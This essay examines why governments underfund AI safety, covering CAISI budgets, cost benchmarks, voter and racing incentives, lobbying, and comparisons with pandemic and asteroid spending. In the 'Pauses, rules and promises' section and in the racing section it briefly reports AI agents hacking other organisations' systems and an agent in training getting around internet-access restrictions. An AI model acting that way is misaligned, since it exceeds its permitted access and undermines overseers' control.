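| American spending per year | Share of Shulman and Thornley's $1 billion | Share of Jones's $300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI now ($11 million) | 1.1% | 0.004% |
| CAISI as requested ($28 million) | 2.8% | 0.009% |
| CAISI as Obernolte would like ($100 million) | 10% | 0.03% |
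| Unsourced estimate, low end ($1 billion) | 100% | 0.3% |
| Unsourced estimate, high end ($2 billion) | 200% | 0.7% |

If the unsourced estimate is right, the United States already spends as much as Shulman and Thornley's AI measures would cost, but less than a hundredth of what Jones recommends.

The benchmarks are so far apart because the cost of reducing a risk can be far lower than the value of reducing it. In the flood example, saving ten lives is worth $100 million, but the council only needs to spend $2 million on the wall. Shulman and Thornley's figure is like the cost of the wall. They estimate the cost of things a government could fund now, such as research on making AI systems do what people intend, research on how neural networks work inside, and work on rules and institutions.

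Jones calculates how much to spend from the value of people's lives and an assumed formula in which more spending always reduces the risk a little further. His model doesn't include specific projects, so he can arrive at a figure of $300 billion even if no one knows what to spend it on.

Neither benchmark is precise. Shulman and Thornley put the cost of their pathogen-monitoring network at $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run, but for AI they say only that the work "might cost up to $10 billion". Once the units in Jones's model are made consistent, his 1% requires a higher risk or more effective spending than he assumes.

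The smaller benchmark is more useful for judging governments today because a legislator can check which projects on a list lack money. American public spending falls far short even of this much lower standard. It is less clear whether company spending makes up the difference. Some of it surely helps, but companies choose research that suits their own products and can keep the results to themselves. Shulman and Thornley's recommendations were also specifically about what a government should fund.

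Shulman and Thornley's AI measures would cost about $3 per American per year. CAISI costs about three cents per American per year, while the British institute will cost about $1.90 per Briton per year if it spreads the extra money over three years. If national self-interest determined this spending, the United States would spend more per person than Britain, since Britain has far fewer people to protect and, by Ord's estimate, puts a much lower value on each statistical life.

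### Pauses, rules and promises

Safety budgets also leave out what companies give up when they stop work on a dangerous system. In 2026 they did this several times.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In response, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

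OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, and promised to resume only when it was confident in its new safeguards, according to the Associated Press. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

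Neither company published what its pauses cost, but the cost could easily exceed the public budgets. If a company with revenue of $50 billion a year lost a tenth of its sales for two weeks because a product was late, it would lose about $190 million, more than CAISI and the enlarged British institute together spend in a year.

Not all of this should be counted as spending on preventing catastrophe. A company whose software breaks into strangers' computers would stop and fix it for ordinary commercial and legal reasons, even if it expected no danger to humanity. The August pauses were also short, and a pause by one company does little to slow its competitors.

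Governments have also restricted or delayed models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the Trump administration imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Such decisions cost the Treasury almost nothing but could cost a company a great deal, so a government that made them often might be doing far more to reduce the risk than its budget suggests. However, these decisions applied only to particular models and set no standard for later ones to meet.

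Laws might last longer. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In Congress, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more reporting of safety incidents, and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who also wants more money for CAISI, and that more than two dozen House members have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation.

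The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and medical devices, so the delay probably has little effect on the risk of extinction.

The weakest of these measures is the accord President Trump signed at the White House on 29 September with the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, which cost very little for firms of their size. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It is also too recent to show whether the companies will keep to it when an auditor's findings are expensive to act on.

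### Would more money help?

Some people think safety research is short of good researchers and good ideas, and that extra money would achieve little. If they are right, low spending doesn't mean the risk is being neglected.

Some evidence supports this view. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told Congress in July that the government finds it especially hard to recruit people who can test AI models. But he said this was because they can easily earn more at private companies, so the problem is largely a shortage of money. He concluded that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources".

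A shortage of qualified researchers is a strong objection to spending 1% of GDP on research, but a poor reason to keep CAISI's funding at $11 million. At $1 million per researcher, Shulman and Thornley's $1 billion a year would employ 1,000 people. Jones's $300 billion would employ 300,000, which is more qualified people than anyone could find soon. A government that tried would mostly bid up the salaries of people already in the field.

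(A country could still give up 1% of GDP by slowing AI down. If a long pause made the economy 1% smaller than it would otherwise have been, that would be a sacrifice on Jones's scale, and it wouldn't require a single new researcher. The talent shortage is therefore an argument about what to buy as well as how much to spend.)

Comparing Britain's institute with CAISI gives a rough test of whether money helps. Transformer says the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, though the official budgets imply a funding ratio of seven or eight. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This one comparison can't separate the effect of money from the effect of better management or closer relations with the companies, but it suggests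 that a bigger budget makes some difference.

CAISI also has problems that money won't solve. No law requires AI companies or other parts of the government to act on its findings. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of AI models, so if it had $100 million a year, it could run many more tests, but the public would not see the results.

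## Why a danger to living voters can still go unfunded

An American could give the government a dollar to help prevent catastrophe. By Shulman and Thornley's figures, their $400 billion package lowers each American's risk of dying within ten years by 0.055 percentage points, which is worth $3,850 to her at $7 million per statistical life. If every dollar reduces the risk equally, hers brings her one 400-billionth of that benefit, or about one hundred-millionth of a dollar.

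The same dollar is worth about $3.20, before discounting, to all 330 million Americans together. If people think only of themselves and nobody can make them pay, they will pay nothing and keep running a risk each of them would gladly have given $1,200 to reduce. Almost everyone in this calculation is alive today, so a population can neglect a deadly danger even when everyone at risk is already born.

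### How much comes back to each country

A government can make its own citizens pay, but part of the benefit still goes abroad, and smaller countries keep a smaller share. The next table uses the same figures, again before discounting.

| Who pays a dollar | What the payer gets back |
|---|---|
| One American | $0.00000001 |
| A country of 5 million people, with the American value of life | 5 cents |
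| Britain, with a fifth of America's population and a fifth of its value of life | 13 cents |
| The United States | $3.20 |
| A group of countries with 1 billion people and the American value of life | $9.60 |

A country of 5 million that acted alone would lose 95 cents of every dollar, so free-riding is enough to explain why it does nothing. At the American value of life, a country needs about 104 million people for the package to pay for itself. If it also discounts at 7% a year and counts only citizens alive today, it needs about 255 million, and the United States is the only rich country that large.

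Free-riding between countries therefore can't explain why the United States hasn't bought this package, though it could explain why the country turns down more expensive ones. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by the same 0.1 points. After discounting, Americans would get back only 65 cents per dollar, so the measure would be worth buying only for a group of countries that split the cost.

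(Actual spending doesn't fit the theory very well, since Britain's AI institute has a much bigger budget than CAISI.)

For the United States, then, something goes wrong between what citizens would gain and what Congress does.

### What a voter gains by finding out

If Congress paid for the package with an equal tax on everyone, each American would pay about $1,200 for something worth $3,850 to her, so she should vote for a candidate who promises it. But first she has to hear about the package, judge whether it would work and find out where the candidates stand.

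If her vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding the election, getting it right is worth $2,640 divided by 10 million, or 0.026 cents. At $30 an hour, that pays for about a thirtieth of a second of her time.

This argument would apply to nearly everything a government does, yet many people follow politics. One reason may be that they aren't completely selfish. The package is worth about $870 billion more to Americans than it costs them, so a one in 10 million chance of securing that gain is worth $87,000. If a voter cares about a stranger's dollar a thousandth as much as her own, an informed vote is worth $87 to her, which justifies nearly three hours of reading. But she may well spend those hours on the issues candidates are already debating, which seldom include extinction.

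### Relief wins votes and preparedness doesn't

The best evidence on how voters treat prevention comes from floods, storms and fires. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of America's 3,141 counties.

They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who lost their crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and plans for earthquakes. Then they looked at whether the president's party did better in a county after spending there went up. They adjusted for how the county usually voted, how the country swung that year and how much damage disasters did.

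When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Nationally, that works out to roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Healy and Malhotra detected no gain in votes from preparedness spending, and their data are precise enough to rule out a gain as large as the one from relief.

Preparedness was nevertheless well worth the money. By their estimate, $1 spent on it prevented an average of about $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Another dollar would achieve somewhat less, since governments presumably do the most urgent projects first. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion a year on relief. Spending an additional $1 per American on preparedness before the 2000 election would have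 cost $291 million and produced a net saving of about $4 billion.

Voters might reward relief because it pays them directly. Healy and Malhotra found some support for this. Payments to individuals won votes, while relief spent on shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won none. They couldn't test this well for preparedness spending, because only 0.4% of it went to individuals.

Another possibility is that voters don't notice preparedness. Larger projects should be easier to notice, but they won no more votes than small ones, which suggests otherwise. However, size is a crude measure of visibility, and Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage. News outlets can ignore a large drainage project but widely cover a president handing out bottled water.

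AI safety has all these disadvantages. Nobody receives a cheque, and voters can't see when a programme has succeeded. If an alignment technique prevents a catastrophe in 2031, the world will look the same to voters in 2032 as it would have if there had never been any danger.

### What voters say when someone asks them

Election results can show that politicians get no credit for prevention, but not whether voters dislike it or just never hear about it. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) therefore argues that political scientists were wrong, for years, to take the county results to mean that voters don't want prevention.

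In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% said they would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would put relief first. Their answers changed little after they read arguments for the other side. Even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government, most wanted prevention to come first.

They also asked people to imagine a governor running for re-election. Some versions of the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief, and others had declined to. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief did.

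People may not act on what they say in surveys, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures devoted to disaster preparedness before voters at general elections. Nine passed (82%), which is close to the 75% rate for all measures that legislatures put to voters over a similar period. Some of the preparedness votes came soon after a disaster, and legislators probably chose moments when they expected to win.

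The survey and the county results can both be right. In the survey, everyone learned what the governor had spent and what it was for. Real voters rarely learn this, and they are much more likely to hear about relief because it follows a disaster already in the news. If that explains the difference, voters would reward prevention they knew about.

Politicians may also misjudge their voters. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. A politician who believes this has little reason to advertise her work on prevention, so voters never hear of it or reward it, which seems to confirm her belief. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports that Short, one of the three survey researchers,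 thinks officials should feel "emboldened" to invest more.

Voters may also doubt that prevention works. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, ran an experiment in southern Malawi, where it floods almost every year. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary candidates for parliament. The descriptions randomly varied whether each candidate had worked on preparedness or relief and whether that work had succeeded.

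Participants gave more credit for trying to provide relief than for trying to prepare, but they valued successful preparedness about as much as successful relief. Each person made six choices, and those who repeatedly saw preparedness succeed became more willing to reward it. Hartmann also describes a study of droughts in Brazil in which voters rewarded preparedness, though less than relief.

This is moderately encouraging for flood defences but rather discouraging for AI safety. People in southern Malawi can see each wet season whether a channel carries the water away. Nobody can learn that way whether a programme prevents extinction, so a doubtful voter has little reason to change her mind. She might learn something from smaller AI accidents if safety measures visibly stopped some of them.

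### Short terms of office

A president serves four years, and a member of the House of Representatives serves two. If the risk that Shulman and Thornley's package removes is spread evenly over ten years, a president who considered only catastrophes during her own term would count 40% of the benefit, or $1.27 per dollar spent instead of $3.20. A House member who did the same would count 64 cents per dollar and should vote against the package.

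Short timelines reduce this problem but don't remove it. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, during the present presidential term. The median expert expects AGI in 2050, six presidential elections from now, and anyone now in office could reasonably expect to have left by then.

Work has often outlasted the people who started it. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began to strengthen the city's levees. It expected to finish in 1978, then in 1991 and then in 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina hit in 2005.

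Even so, Healy and Malhotra's results count against short terms as the main explanation. About 45% of preparedness spending went to projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, so the president could have claimed all the credit, but these projects won no votes either. Voters also didn't respond mainly to spending in the last year before an election, as they would if they were simply shortsighted.

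This test is weaker than it looks, because a levee finished during a term may not have stopped a flood before that term ended. The paper also tests whether earlier preparedness won the president's party votes where disasters later struck. It finds no sign that it did, but by then a different party was sometimes in power.

A politician also has interests apart from her career. A catastrophe that kills everyone in 2035 would kill her even if she had left office by then. She has at least as much selfish reason to prevent it as other citizens do, and unlike them she can do a great deal about it. A short term in office can explain her inaction only if she cares much more about winning the next election than about her own survival, or doesn't think the danger is real.

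### Racing for private gains

So far, few people have been willing to pay for safety, and some people have a lot to gain by making the danger worse.

Suppose two companies are racing to build an AI system worth $1 trillion to whoever finishes first. Each company has a million owners with equal shares. If both do their safety work, each has an even chance of winning. A company that skips this work while the other does it raises its chance to 90%. Each company that skips it also adds one percentage point to the risk that everyone dies. At $10 million per statistical life, that added risk costs each person $100,000.

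The table shows what one company's owners each gain or lose, compared with a race in which both companies are careful.

| | The other company is careful | The other company rushes |
|---|---|---|
| This company is careful | $0 | −$500,000 |
| This company rushes | +$300,000 | −$200,000 |

A company's owners do better if it rushes, whatever the other company does. If both companies rush, each again has an even chance of winning, and the added danger leaves every owner $200,000 worse off. The other 8 billion people face the same danger but own no shares.

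A law that made both companies do their safety work would leave even their owners better off, but it would have to bind every serious competitor. If one company is American and the other Chinese, the same table applies to their governments, with military advantage in place of profits, and neither government can pass a law for both countries.

The numbers in the table are invented, and a smaller prize or a greater danger would make caution the better choice. If rushing added five points of risk instead of one, each owner would lose safety worth $500,000 to gain $400,000 in expected profit. If selfish owners believed this, they would be careful even if their rivals weren't.

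Companies may not all recognize the danger. Shulman and Thornley point out that the people most likely to deploy a dangerous system are those who most underestimate its dangers. Suppose five companies could launch the same system, and they put the risk at 2%, 6%, 10%, 15% and 30%. Each will launch if its own estimate is below 5%. The company with the 2% estimate launches, even though the average estimate is 12.6%. Adding more companies makes it more likely that at least one will be too optimistic.

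Companies sometimes slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' systems. But those pauses were short, and companies can more easily act on a danger that embarrasses them immediately than on one that might kill everybody later.

Racing explains well why companies cut corners and why governments hesitate to slow them down, but it explains CAISI's budget poorly. A government could spend another $1 billion on safety research without delaying anyone, and it could share the results with its own companies.

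### Organised money

Suppose a proposed safety rule would cost one company $1 billion and would be worth $100 to every American. The country would gain $33 billion and lose $1 billion. The company should still be willing to spend $50 million on lobbyists and campaign advertisements if that lowers the chance of the rule passing by more than five percentage points. An individual citizen won't give even $50 to defend her $100, because her donation makes almost no difference to the result.

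The people who would benefit from the rule also free-ride, which is why a small group with a lot at stake can defeat a large group with much more at stake in total.

Groups for and against AI regulation together spent roughly $60 million on the Manhattan primary, more than five times CAISI's yearly budget.

But people on both sides spent the money, so the picture of an organised industry and an unorganised public is at least partly wrong. A few rich donors who worry about AI can overcome free-riding by paying for everyone else, just as one rich household could pay for a town's flood wall. Large spending also doesn't prove large influence, since donors often give to candidates who would have agreed with them anyway.

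Lobbying has the same limitation as racing. A company has an obvious motive to fight rules that delay its products or make it pay for damage, but much less reason to fight government grants for safety research. It might welcome them, because it could use the results without paying for them. Lobbying is therefore a more plausible cause of weak laws than of small safety budgets.

### The paradox of doom

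Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who accept that extinction is likely become more impatient, and therefore less willing to invest in preventing it.

In their model, humanity has a chance *M* of going extinct each year. If it survives, each person has a chance *m* of dying from something else. A person's chance of being alive after *t* years is therefore

[(1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)]^*t*.

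A selfish person with no other reason for impatience gives consumption in year *t* exactly this weight. She does not care whether she dies alone or with everyone else.

If someone values her descendants' consumption as much as her own, and births replace deaths, the risk of her own death is no reason to discount future consumption, because her family will go on consuming after she dies. Only the risk of extinction is a reason to discount it, so she gives consumption *t* periods from now a weight of (1 − *M*)^*t*, where *M* is the probability of extinction in each period.

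The next table shows the weight each person gives to a benefit 20 years away, assuming a 2.5% yearly chance of dying from something else.

| Yearly chance of extinction | Selfish person | Person who values her descendants equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 1% | 49% | 82% |
| 5% | 22% | 36% |

So belief in extinction makes both people less patient. Growiec and Prettner conclude that it weakens the incentive to prevent extinction, which makes extinction even more likely.

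That last step goes beyond the model, in which the risk is constant and nobody can reduce it. Growiec and Prettner's one exception is that people might still approve a measure if they believed it would lower the risk. That exception is very large, since nobody would propose a prevention measure they expected to fail.

Prevention is easy to add to the selfish version. A person's expected remaining life is 1 divided by her yearly chance of dying from any cause, so a measure that permanently lowers *M* lengthens it. The next table gives the extra life from two such measures, again with *m* at 2.5%.

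| Yearly chance of extinction | Gain from removing a tenth of the risk | Gain from removing 0.1 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 months | 18 months |
| 1% | 10 months | 10 months |
| 2.5% | 13 months | 5 months |
| 10% | 8 months | 1 month |

The last column shows the paradox, which is that removing a fixed 0.1 percentage points of risk is worth much less to someone who expects to die in another year's catastrophe anyway. But if a measure removes a fixed share of the danger, it becomes more valuable as the believed risk rises, until that risk is about as high as the ordinary risk of death. In this example, that happens at 2.5% a year, or about 22% per decade. Even Geoffrey Hinton's 10% per decade is below that level, at about 1% a year.

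For most people, then, taking the danger more seriously should make them more willing to pay for such measures, and someone who thinks the risk is zero has no reason to pay for them.

The effect on patience is probably small in practice too. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by an average of about 33% a year. Adding one percentage point for extinction risk would hardly change that rate. The argument also depends on what people believe, and polls suggest that most Americans don't expect AI to kill them soon.

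The paradox matters most for slow projects. A research programme that lowers the risk only after 20 years is worth much less to someone who doubts that anyone will be around by then. Someone who believes in short timelines should favour measures that work quickly.

### Pandemics

If governments neglect catastrophes mainly because the victims are unborn, we would expect them to guard well against pandemics, which mostly kill people who are already alive.

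Rich countries had plenty of warning before Covid-19. The Australian Treasury lecture lists SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika, and notes that many of these countries still didn't have enough protective equipment or testing capacity by early 2020. Covid-19 then killed more than 1.2 million Americans, counting only confirmed deaths.

Money was not the obstacle during the pandemic, since Congress passed relief laws worth trillions of dollars in 2020 and 2021. Much of that money went directly to households and businesses, the kind of spending that won votes in the county data.

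The Biden administration then asked for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for the next pandemic. The plan included better protective equipment and prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause one. Each trillion dollars of relief would have paid for the plan 11 times over. Congress never approved the request, although annual budgets continued to fund some preparedness.

At the requested $17.6 billion a year, the plan would have been a good investment on fairly modest assumptions. Shulman and Thornley assume that another pandemic would cost $16 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening each year. On those figures, the plan would pay for itself by lowering the annual chance to 0.89%. The $16 trillion is probably too low, because it is based on 625,000 American deaths, about half the eventual number.

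This is strong evidence that a danger can go underfunded even when its victims are voters and a million of them have just died. It is harder to say why, but voters don't seem to have opposed preparing. In the survey by Gilens and colleagues, most people thought, looking back, that the government had spent too little on pandemic preparation before Covid-19. Even most Trump voters and most people who distrusted the government thought so. Members of Congress may have misread their voters, felt that they had already spent enough, or doubted that the administration would use the money well.

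Attention also fades after a disaster. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their main concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, but that can hardly account for the whole fall. (Support for disaster prevention across the country was steadier. It fell by about seven points on a 100-point scale between 2021 and 2023.)

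Sometimes Congress and voters do act before the attention fades. After Katrina, Congress provided $3.6 billion for levees and other flood control. In 2006, Californians approved $4.1 billion for their own flood defences, with 64% in favour. Experts had been warning them about the levees since before the storm. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent heavily on airport security, which passengers see every time they fly. Healy and Malhotra suspect this spending may even have been too much.

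### Asteroids

The danger from asteroids lies almost entirely in the far future. Chevalier roughly estimates the current chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population at 1.2 in 100,000 per decade. At that rate, there is about a 99.99% chance that no such asteroid will arrive in the next 80 years, by which time nearly everyone alive today will have died of other causes.

The absence of victims is not enough to stop a government from acting. The United States, for example, has spent up to $3 billion on finding and deflecting asteroids.

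Chevalier estimates that the programme saved about 4,000 living Americans. At $10 million each, saving them was worth $40 billion, so people who cared only about themselves would also have wanted the programme, and probably a bigger one. The programme therefore doesn't show that Congress was thinking of the unborn.

The returns and costs also make Congress's choice between the two dangers less surprising. The asteroid programme returned about $13 for every dollar spent, while the pandemic plan would have returned less than $2 if it had lowered the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8%. The plan also cost about 30 times as much and would have needed all its money within five years.

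Other differences could explain the funding. Astronomers can publish a list of the asteroids they have found, so the programme can show results even if nothing ever hits the Earth. One agency can do most of the work, and no company profits from making an impact more likely.

Two cases are too few to show how much each of these differences matters. They do show that a government may fail to pay for protection even when the victims would be living voters, as with the pandemic request, and may fund it when most of the victims are unborn, as with the asteroid programme. We can't infer from either case how much more Congress would spend on AI safety if it expected a catastrophe in ten years instead of 150, because pandemics and asteroids also differ in price, politics and visible results. To find out, someone would have to compare spending on the same danger before and after its expected date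 changed.
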